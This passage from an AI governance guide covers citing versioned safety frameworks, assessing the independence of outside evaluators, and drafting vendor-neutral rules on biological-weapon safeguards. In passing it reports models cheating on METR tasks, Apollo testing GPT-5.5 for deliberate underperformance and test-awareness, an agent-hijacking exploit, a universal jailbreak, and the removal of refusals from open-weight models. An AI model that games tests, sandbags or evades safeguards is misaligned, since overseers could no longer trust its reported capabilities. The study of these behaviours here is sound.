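The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and re-examined 249 after repeat runs disagreed. The reliability checks also used Claude models, and no second person coded anything independently. Anthropic makes Claude, and the study includes Anthropic's framework. Two other Claude models coded a sample, and their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent was below the usual minimum for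 even tentative conclusions.

The strict rate is more stable than the lenient rate. It fell only from 67 to 64 per cent after the re-examination, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. But the strict rate also depends on how finely a document is divided, and is 49 per cent when counted by section instead of by commitment. The safest reading is that companies' own accounts fail to clearly identify roughly half to two-thirds of the changes that matter.

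California and the EU already require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but a general explanation can meet the requirement. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. Until they do, anyone citing a framework has to compare the versions themselves.

### Keeping a citation up to date

A citation should identify the exact version, date and section. Phrases such as "the supplier's safety framework, as amended" are risky because they let the supplier rewrite the agency's rule. If an agency had required Anthropic in January 2026 to follow whatever version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was current, the agency's rule would have lost the pause commitment in February without anyone at the agency deciding to remove it.

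The agency should also save a copy of the document and ask a public archive to save another, because providers sometimes remove old versions. Zhu found a changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework that described four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three from the hosting site, so nobody could check the changelog against the texts.

A saved copy is more useful with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file. Most computers can calculate one with a standard method such as SHA-256. Zhu found nine cases in which a provider had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta kept the label "version 1.1" on a file that changed the scope of its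 whole framework, which no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

A different hash shows only that something has changed, so someone still has to compare the texts. Because a web page can produce a new hash every time it loads, it is better to save the page as a file and hash the file.

Each citation also needs an expiry date. The periods in the table are suggestions, and an agency should shorten them where a mistake would have serious consequences.

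| What the document cites | When the citation expires | What forces an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| Test result or product description | After six months | A new model behind the same product name, a correction by the provider, or an outside test with a different result |
| Commitment in a safety framework | After twelve months | A new version, a changed file under the old label, or a credible report of a breach |
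| Goal in a roadmap | One month after the target date | A new date, new wording or the goal's removal |
| Forecast | On the forecast date, or after six months if that is sooner | A revised forecast or a result that makes it implausible |

The month's grace for roadmap goals allows for late reporting. Anthropic, for example, published the outcomes of its 30 September and 1 October goals on 19 October. Frameworks need more than an expiry date. Anthropic revised its framework four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about once every five weeks, and a yearly review could have missed every revision. Somebody should be responsible for checking the provider's page each month or following a service that does, such as the Midas Project's public tracker of edits to AI companies' policies.

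When a citation expires, the agency should stop relying on the statement until someone has confirmed it. If the default is to carry on, an overdue review has no consequences and probably won't happen.

Suppose the agency has relied on Orrin Labs' promise to retest its weapons filter every three months. Its record might read: "Orrin Labs safety framework, version 2.1, 3 March 2026, section 4. Copy and hash saved on 10 March 2026. Reliance ends on 3 March 2027, or when Orrin Labs changes section 4, replaces the model or misses a retest." If version 2.2 appears in June, the reviewer should compare the two versions of section 4 rather than rely on the changelog. Going by Zhu's strict rate, the changelog would have about a one in three chance of clearly describing a material change.

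If the comparison shows that the promise has become stronger, or that only the numbering has changed, the agency can update the citation and keep its decision. If the promise has become weaker, for example from "every three months" to "regularly", the agency should ask whether it would make the same decision based on the new wording.

A small agency doesn't have time to do all this for every footnote. It can give most citations a version, a date and a saved copy, and reserve the hash, expiry date and monthly check for the few statements that would change a decision if they were out of date.

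## Outside evaluators, validation and endorsement

Suppose Orrin Labs adds a sentence to its system card: "The independent evaluator Halden Lab assessed Orrin Chat before release." (Halden Lab is also fictional.) The sentence would be true even if Halden Lab had spent one afternoon with the chatbot and concluded that the weapons filter was useless. Before the agency treats Orrin Labs' claims about the filter as validated, it needs to know what Halden Lab tested, with what access and for how long. It should also ask who paid for the assessment, whether Orrin Labs could edit or delay the report, and whether Halden Lab accepts Orrin Labs' summary of it.

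### What the evaluator could see

METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 led some people to think of it as an auditor. METR has since written that the tests shouldn't be considered audits, and described them as informal pilots or research collaborations. The testers had signed confidentiality agreements that gave them no right or duty to tell outsiders what they found, and there was no formal expectation that their findings would affect the release. With GPT-4, they couldn't train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and they never had the final version, which was better at some of the things they were testing. OpenAI disclosed these last two limits in its system card, but a reader who knows only that an outside group tested GPT-4 wouldn't be aware of them.

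Time matters as much as access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes light automated testing that takes one to two weeks, including quality checks, and full expert red-teaming that can take several weeks. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the July break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six days can be enough to confirm that something went wrong, but it is hardly enough to rule out other problems.

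Before February 2025, the institute also wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. Testing has improved since, but nobody yet knows how close a test comes to the most a model can do, which was one of the institute's reasons. The institute's recent attack simulation supported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are dangerous, which is much easier to support than a claim that a model is safe.

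Even a competent outside evaluator may have to rely on the provider's own figures. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still judged that the model was below OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgment is useful as expert opinion, but the scores OpenAI shared are not independent evidence for its claim.

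### Who paid, and who could change the report

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the developer might not invite it back after a harsh report.

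Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. A governance document that cites Accenture's findings should mention the payment, although none of this makes the findings false, and companies pay their financial auditors too.

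Control over publication can matter more than money. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

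The effect of such a right depends on how a company can use it. In the earlier example, a good filter passed an independent test with probability 0.90 and a poor one with probability 0.20, and a pass raised the agency's belief that the filter was good from 0.79 to 0.94. If Orrin Labs hires only Halden Lab and can block an unfavorable report, a favorable report is still equally strong evidence, because blocking reports doesn't make a poor filter more likely to pass. A favorable report is weaker evidence if Orrin Labs can choose among several laboratories' reports or soften what they write.

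| Orrin Labs' control | Probability of a favourable report if the filter is good | Probability if it is poor | Likelihood ratio | The agency's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a right to block the only report | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.94 |
| It hires three laboratories and releases one favourable report | 0.999 | 0.488 | 2.05 | 0.88 |
| It can make half of all unfavourable reports read as favourable | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.85 |

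The middle row assumes that the three laboratories' mistakes are unrelated, so a poor filter fails all three tests with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. In the last row, the outside report is exactly as strong as evidence as Orrin Labs' own unsupported statement. Neither of the lower figures reaches the 0.90 the agency needed for the full purchase. The agency should ask Orrin Labs both how many outsiders tested the filter and what the published report found.

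A provider's summary can also be accurate and still leave out what worried the evaluator. Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it knew that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports both findings. A model card that said only "Apollo found little sign of deliberate underperformance" would also have been accurate. The agency should read the evaluator's own report or, if there isn't one, ask the evaluator whether the provider's summary is fair.

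### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The negotiations that followed were partly about who would control publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

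CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo for four months, and six weeks for Transluce. METR and Goodfire also take part. |
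| Access | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | An agreed scope for each assessor, and no access to internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. |

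METR's access at Anthropic is clearly broader, but the label "independent evaluator" covers weaker arrangements there too. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An agency could reasonably ask how a paid contractor such as Accenture will meet that test.

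The main dispute at OpenAI is about conversations with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

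OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The section headings of its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed consider the programme a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's September promise, and judging by the published terms, they are right. The programme still allows more outside scrutiny of internal models than most developers do.

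For a governance writer, what the four assessments cover matters more than the argument over the promise. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will examine how good the company's alignment tests are. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. A document that cites the assessments as evidence that OpenAI keeps its commitments would therefore be claiming more than they cover.

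Publication terms also affect how much a reader can learn from a finding. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". Even if that is true, readers have to take most of the second report's conclusions on trust. Both reports are outside checks, at evidence grade 3, but readers can challenge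 the reasoning in the first far more easily than in the second.

Delay is harder to notice than redaction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. That is normal and sensible for a security flaw, but an agency that buys the product during the delay won't know about the finding. Agencies should therefore ask bidders whether any outside assessment is finished but unpublished.

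### Assurance levels and Audit Cards

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It also calls for audits to cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

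These levels describe how thorough an audit was, but a purchasing officer could easily misread them as grades for the product. A high-level audit might conclude that a model is dangerous, and one at the lowest level might find nothing wrong, so "Audited at level 2" means little without the finding. An agency can use the levels to compare two audits that reached the same conclusion and to tell bidders how thorough an audit it expects.

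*Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and three co-authors, proposes a more modest approach in which evaluators publish the context readers need to interpret their results. Each evaluator would report who the auditors are, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the auditors' access and resources, the integrity of the process (including conflicts of interest and the developer's influence over the report), and how others can review or challenge the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports the team examined left out important items such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access.

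An agency can use the six subjects as a questionnaire even if the evaluator has never heard of Audit Cards. The answers will usually show whether the evaluator could have found a problem, but they won't prove that the test was good, just as a complete model card doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss-of-control risk (the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI) are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor could therefore confirm every claim a company makes without examining the largest risks.

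Cotra wants outsiders to investigate more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from one another's methods, which they rarely share privately. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra admits that her own side falls short of this, since METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

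Cotra's objection is strong for a conclusion such as "catastrophic risk is low", but much weaker for "the filter stops 95 per cent of these requests", which an outsider can test now. The work Apollo has agreed to do at OpenAI falls in between. OpenAI has given it four claims to assess, including that its models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute that claim, so it is more checkable than most safety conclusions. A governance writer can apply her point without waiting for better science, by asking the provider to restate a vague claim until both sides agree on what result would refute it.

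### What limited tests still find

The record doesn't support the conclusion that most outside testing is for show. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

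The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got the model to give harmful cybersecurity help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could handle software tasks of about 13 hours. That estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers checked the runs and discounted successes that came from cheating. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found faults in arguments whose conclusions it accepted.

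One working attack proves that a flaw exists, even if the testers saw little of the rest of the system. An agency should therefore take seriously a fault found by an evaluator with limited access, but be slow to treat the system as cleared if that evaluator reports no faults.

### Four slips from evidence to approval

Most overstatements in governance documents probably come from writers who don't notice how a sentence will read to someone else.

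Drafters often treat a named evaluator as a certifier, and providers' own wording encourages this. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that outside testers such as METR and Apollo "add an additional layer of validation". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such tests "help validate safety claims". Both phrases are defensible, since a test can contribute to validation without completing it. But a drafter who shortens them to "validated by METR" gives METR a role it has repeatedly declined.

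A public body's mention of a product can also look like a recommendation. The UK institute says it chooses models likely to match or surpass the state of the art, so its decision to test a model reflects the model's capability. In its December results, the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a simulated company network. Some buyers will still read a supplier's truthful claim that its product was "tested by the UK government" as praise.

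For decades, NIST has had to name commercial products without endorsing them, because its scientists must identify the instruments they use. Its publications commonly carry a notice that it identifies these products only to describe a procedure or concept adequately. Under the notice, naming a product implies neither recommendation nor endorsement, nor that the product is "necessarily the best available for the purpose". An agency can include a similar notice in one sentence. Such a notice works best when the surrounding text is neutral, and it won't cancel the endorsement implied by a rule that tells suppliers to match a named company's safeguards.

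It is a mistake for a governance framework to claim that a provider's roadmap validates it because the two are similar. For example, a city's framework might require central records of all important AI development work, and Anthropic aims to have such records by January 2027. The city may have taken the idea from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from an older source. Even if they reached it separately, the match would show only that two groups like the idea. Anthropic hasn't reported the outcome yet, and nobody has shown that keeping the records makes AI safer. To validate the requirement, somebody would have to compare what happens with and without it.

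The hardest mistake to notice is treating a standard as independent support for a developer's practice when the standard was based on that practice. In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports state the claim under test, the computing budget, the software around the model and the checks for cheating, and it hopes these recommendations will inform national and international standards. Suppose a standards body adopts them and cites OpenAI's practice as the reason. OpenAI could then report that its evaluations follow the standard. California's SB 53 would give it a legal reason to do so, because large developers must describe how they incorporate standards into their frameworks. A reader would see OpenAI and the standards body agreeing, although both documents would rest on OpenAI's judgment.

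OpenAI's advice is mostly good, and standards bodies should listen to the people who run the tests. They can avoid circular reasoning by giving a reason that doesn't come from the company. For the computing budget, they could cite the UK institute's finding that a low limit makes AI agents look weaker than they are. If the only support for a requirement is that a leading provider already does it, standards bodies should say so in the standard.

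Advertising law addresses similar problems from the company's side. The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the US ban on deceptive advertising to endorsements. An advertiser must disclose a connection with an endorser, such as a payment, that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. It can't distort the endorser's opinion by rewording the endorsement. An expert must have examined the product as thoroughly as other experts would normally think necessary. The advertiser may keep using an expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the expert still holds that view.

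In 2014 the FTC also settled with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, over charges that the company had skipped its promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times. The guides cover marketing, so they may not apply to a technical system card and certainly don't apply to a city's procurement rules. Even so, governance writers should probably keep claims out of a rule if they wouldn't be allowed to make them in an advertisement.

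### Wording that keeps the claim at its proper size

Five habits prevent most of these slips:

- Name an evaluator only together with what it found.
- Use the verb the evaluator would use, such as "tested" or "reviewed", and keep "audited", "validated" and "certified" for cases in which the evaluator accepts the word.
- Give the version, the date and the main test conditions next to the result.
- Mention payment, and any right to block or redact the report, wherever a reader would otherwise assume there was none.
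- Explain why the document names a product, if it has to name one at all.

The following sentences break these rules in ways that a busy reviewer might miss.

| Faulty sentence | What is wrong | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "METR validated the safety of GPT-5.6 Sol." | METR mainly tested capabilities, and it asks readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. | "In June 2026, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's 'critical' threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on scores from OpenAI, which had the right to approve the report." |
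| "Staff should use government-tested models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra." | The test measured how well the model attacks a network, and the sentence turns it into a recommendation. | "The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, can take over a simulated network from a foothold inside. It did not assess the model for office use." |
| "Anthropic's roadmap confirms that our framework is sound." | Similarity isn't a test, and the roadmap contains goals. | "Our requirement for central records resembles a goal in Anthropic's roadmap. We have not yet tested whether it reduces risk." |

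The better versions are longer. If a document has no room for the qualifications, dropping the claim is usually safer than keeping the short version.

### One entry in a register of evidence

An agency that relies on more than a few claims should keep a register of them, so that all its documents describe the same evidence in the same way. Suppose Halden Lab has now tested Orrin Chat's filter properly, at the agency's expense. A complete entry could look like this.

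| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With its weapons filter on, Orrin Chat refuses at least 95 per cent of requests in English for help with making a weapon. |
| Source and version | Orrin Labs system card, version 1.3, 14 September 2026, section 6. Copy and hash saved on 16 September 2026. |
| Grade | 3 (checked by an outsider with adequate access) |
| Corroboration | Halden Lab report, 12 October 2026. Halden Lab wrote 1,000 requests and sent them to the version on sale over nine working days. The product refused 981. |
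| Independence | The agency paid. Orrin Labs could ask for the redaction of individual requests but could not block or delay the report. Halden Lab has confirmed that this entry describes its work fairly. |
| Not covered | Other languages, use as an agent, and whether the filter runs on every route to the model |
| Permitted use | May support the purchase of Orrin Chat for staff who work in English. Writers may state that Halden Lab tested the filter, with the date and result. They may not call the product safe, certified or approved. |
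| Review date | 12 April 2027, or earlier if Orrin Labs changes the model or the filter, or another test gives a different result |

The grade applies only to the claim in the first row of Orrin Labs' card. If the card also states that the filter runs on all traffic, that claim needs its own entry, which for now would be grade 1. The agency might well make the purchase conditional on an answer, since the gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months without anyone outside the company knowing.

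The 95 per cent in the claim is lower than the 98.1 per cent Halden Lab measured. With 1,000 requests, chance alone could move the result by nearly one percentage point either way, and real users will phrase requests in ways Halden Lab didn't think of. The agency chose a figure it could still defend if the next test came out slightly worse.

Colleagues will consult the "permitted use" row most often. Someone drafting a press release can see there that the evidence doesn't allow her to call the chatbot "independently certified". To claim more than the row permits, she would first need new evidence to get the entry changed.

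## Turning one developer's practice into a requirement for any developer

The agency's register entry can support a decision about Orrin Chat, but a rule also has to work for suppliers whose documents nobody at the agency has read. Drafters often start from one provider's document because it is the most detailed text available. But the provider wrote it around its own products, tests and risk levels, which tend to end up in the rule.

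Suppose a drafter relies on Orrin Labs' safety framework and writes, "Suppliers must have a weapons filter equivalent to Orrin Labs' Level 2 filter." A rival can't find out whether its own filter is equivalent. A company whose customers download the model and run it themselves can't impose a filter at all. Orrin Labs could also change the rule by redefining Level 2. A vendor-independent requirement avoids these problems by stating what a safeguard must do and how a supplier must prove that it does so, without naming any provider's product, test or risk level.

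### Seven steps and two tests

1. Collect the practice from at least three providers, in their current wording, with versions and dates. A single document doesn't show which features are just that company's habits.
2. State the risk that the practice addresses and the function it performs. A weapons filter is a means. Its function is to keep people who want a weapon from getting useful help.
3. Strip out product names, private tests and company risk levels.
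4. Write the required outcome so that a reader can imagine a result that would breach it.
5. Say what proof the rule accepts and who may supply it.
6. Set the trigger, meaning the event that makes the rule apply, and a review date. Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a dangerous ability triggers stricter safeguards. That structure is worth borrowing even when the company's thresholds are not.
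7. Keep the sources in an annex, with the reason for using each one. The annex explains the rule but is not part of it.

The drafter then asks whether other providers, including those that release their models' weights, could meet the rule, and whether any could fail it. A rule that every provider meets does nothing, while one that some could never meet bans their way of working. A regulator may want such a ban, but should state it explicitly.

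She also asks whether the rule would still make sense if the source document were withdrawn. If readers would need that document to understand the rule, she hasn't finished step 3.

Three providers that follow the same practice should count as fewer than three independent endorsements of it. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind cites both companies' work as background to its own. Their agreement is good evidence that a practice is feasible for large companies, but much weaker evidence that it works.

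### What three providers have written about biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tie safeguards against biological misuse to a capability level they define themselves. The table compares the levels they set for misuse by people with limited skills or resources. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

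| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Whom the model would help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
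| How much it would help | It could "significantly help" them make or obtain weapons and use them. | It gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. | It gives them "uplift" (extra ability) in the company's reference scenarios. |
| Compared with what | Not stated for this level | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
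| Response | Filters, access controls, attack testing and security at least as strong as the existing ones | Safeguards that meet the company's "High" standard before external release | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and a safety case before external release |
| Who decides whether that is enough | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | An internal governance body |
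| Allowance for rivals | None. It plans to keep these protections whatever others do. | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them, on certain conditions. | It takes rivals' models into account when judging how much risk its own adds. |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

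The companies describe similar people and a similar kind of harm, but their labels don't match. Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" resembles OpenAI's "High" level. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for a model that could help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or carry out the whole process without a person. A rule for "models at a critical level" would cover different models depending on which company's definition applied.

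There is also less evidence behind the chemical half of these levels. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) traces 74 claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card to 22 requirements that the card implies but never states. Of those claims, 29 concern a single requirement, that the model have little or no chemical or biological capability. In the paper's diagram of the argument, the biological side has three lines of support besides the safeguards, while the chemical side has only one assessment against a threshold. A drafter who copied "chemical and biological" from the frameworks would be assuming that tests for one apply to the other, so the rule below covers only biological weapons.

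### A requirement that names no provider

An office buying chatbots cannot set such a rule, so suppose a national regulator writes it. The three companies' safeguards all serve to keep people without specialist training from getting much closer to a mass-casualty weapon than they could without AI. The numbers in this draft are invented, and a real regulator would need biosecurity experts to choose the actual values.

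| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Before a provider makes an AI model available outside the company, it must show that the model would not raise by more than 10 percentage points the share of people with basic scientific training who can complete the test tasks. The comparison is with similar people who use no generative AI. The limit applies to the model in any form that users can obtain, or can produce with up to $50,000 of computing. |
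| Test tasks | Harmless tasks that need the same skills as making and using a biological weapon able to kill 1,000 people. The regulator's experts choose them and keep them confidential. |
| Accepted proof (any one) | (a) Without safeguards, the model does no better than people with basic training on a confidential screening test. (b) An outside team that knows how the safeguards work spends 500 hours attacking them and gets useful help on no more than 5 per cent of a confidential set of requests. Records also show that the safeguards cover every route to the model. (c) In a trial with volunteers, the whole 95 per cent interval for the rise lies below 10 points. |
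| Who may supply it | A public AI safety institute, or a laboratory that the regulator has approved and that has no financial interest in the provider. The provider may redact dangerous details but may not block the finding. |
| Trigger | First release outside the company, release of the weights, permission for customers to retrain the model, a rise of 5 points on the screening test, or discovery of a reliable way round the safeguards |
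| Review | After 12 months, or earlier if a source in the annex changes its threshold or its reasons |
| Annex | The three frameworks, with versions, dates and saved copies |

The 10-point limit addresses a criticism of OpenAI's wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the "High" level could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Any figure would remove this ambiguity, but the figure chosen determines how large a trial has to be.

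Suppose one volunteer in ten completes the tasks without AI. With 200 people in each group and similar success rates in both, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 percentage points either way. A model with a measured rise of 3 points would pass, because the top of the interval is about 9. To halve the margin, the regulator would need four times as many people, or 800 in each group. Ten points is a lenient limit, since it would allow the share of successful volunteers to double from 10 to 20 per cent. A regulator with money for larger trials should probably set it lower.

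The comparison group matters as much as the limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds against a world without today's AI, but both take rivals' releases into account when they decide on safeguards. Suppose the rule compared each new model with the best one already available, and each model raised the share of people who could do the tasks by 8 percentage points, which was under the limit. Every release would pass, even though five of them would raise that share by 40 points.

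A fixed comparison can also force a provider to restrict a model when similar help is already free to download, which inconveniences honest researchers and protects hardly anyone. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company admits the change publicly, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. The regulator could keep the fixed comparison and grant published exceptions on similar conditions.

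### Applying the two tests

| Provider | How it could meet the rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A large company that sells access to its model | Outsiders can't get past its filter, and the filter covers every route. | The attackers find a reliable way through, or some traffic bypasses the filter. |
| A small company with a modest model | The screening test shows that the model knows too little to help. | The model does unexpectedly well, and the company has no tested safeguards. |
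| A company that releases its model's weights | The model stays within the limit even after the testers retrain it, perhaps because its developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. | The testers cheaply remove its refusals, and it then gives substantial help. |

The last row is the reason for the clause about what users can produce with $50,000 of computing. Once people have the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't take the weights back. OpenAI's framework already gives retraining as an example of how to test a model whose weights will be released.

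Supporters of open models might reply that the rule is neutral in wording but not in effect. A company that sells access can add a filter to a very capable model, whereas one that releases weights may have to withhold the model. They are right about the effect, and the loss to researchers and small businesses could be large. Google DeepMind's framework allows an exception to its usual security level if the company judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. A regulator that wants such an exception should make that judgment itself, because a company that wants to release a model is badly placed to weigh the risks to everyone else.

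OpenAI's framework shows why the withdrawal test matters. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared that level for cybersecurity. On 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at "Critical" while still linking to the April 2025 framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development or release.

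A rule that required "safeguards meeting OpenAI's High standard" would have been hard to interpret throughout that period, while the draft rule would have needed only a new entry in its annex. The regulator should still ask why a source has changed, because if OpenAI had found that novices gain much less from AI than it had feared, the draft rule would still have been clear but might no longer have been necessary.

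### How a translation goes wrong

A rule that keeps only what all three frameworks contain can be weaker than any of them. All three let the company decide whether its own safeguards are good enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomes much of the latest version but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of capabilities only for models that it thinks need deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". No company's text requires an outside finding, but the draft rule does because it needs one to serve its purpose.

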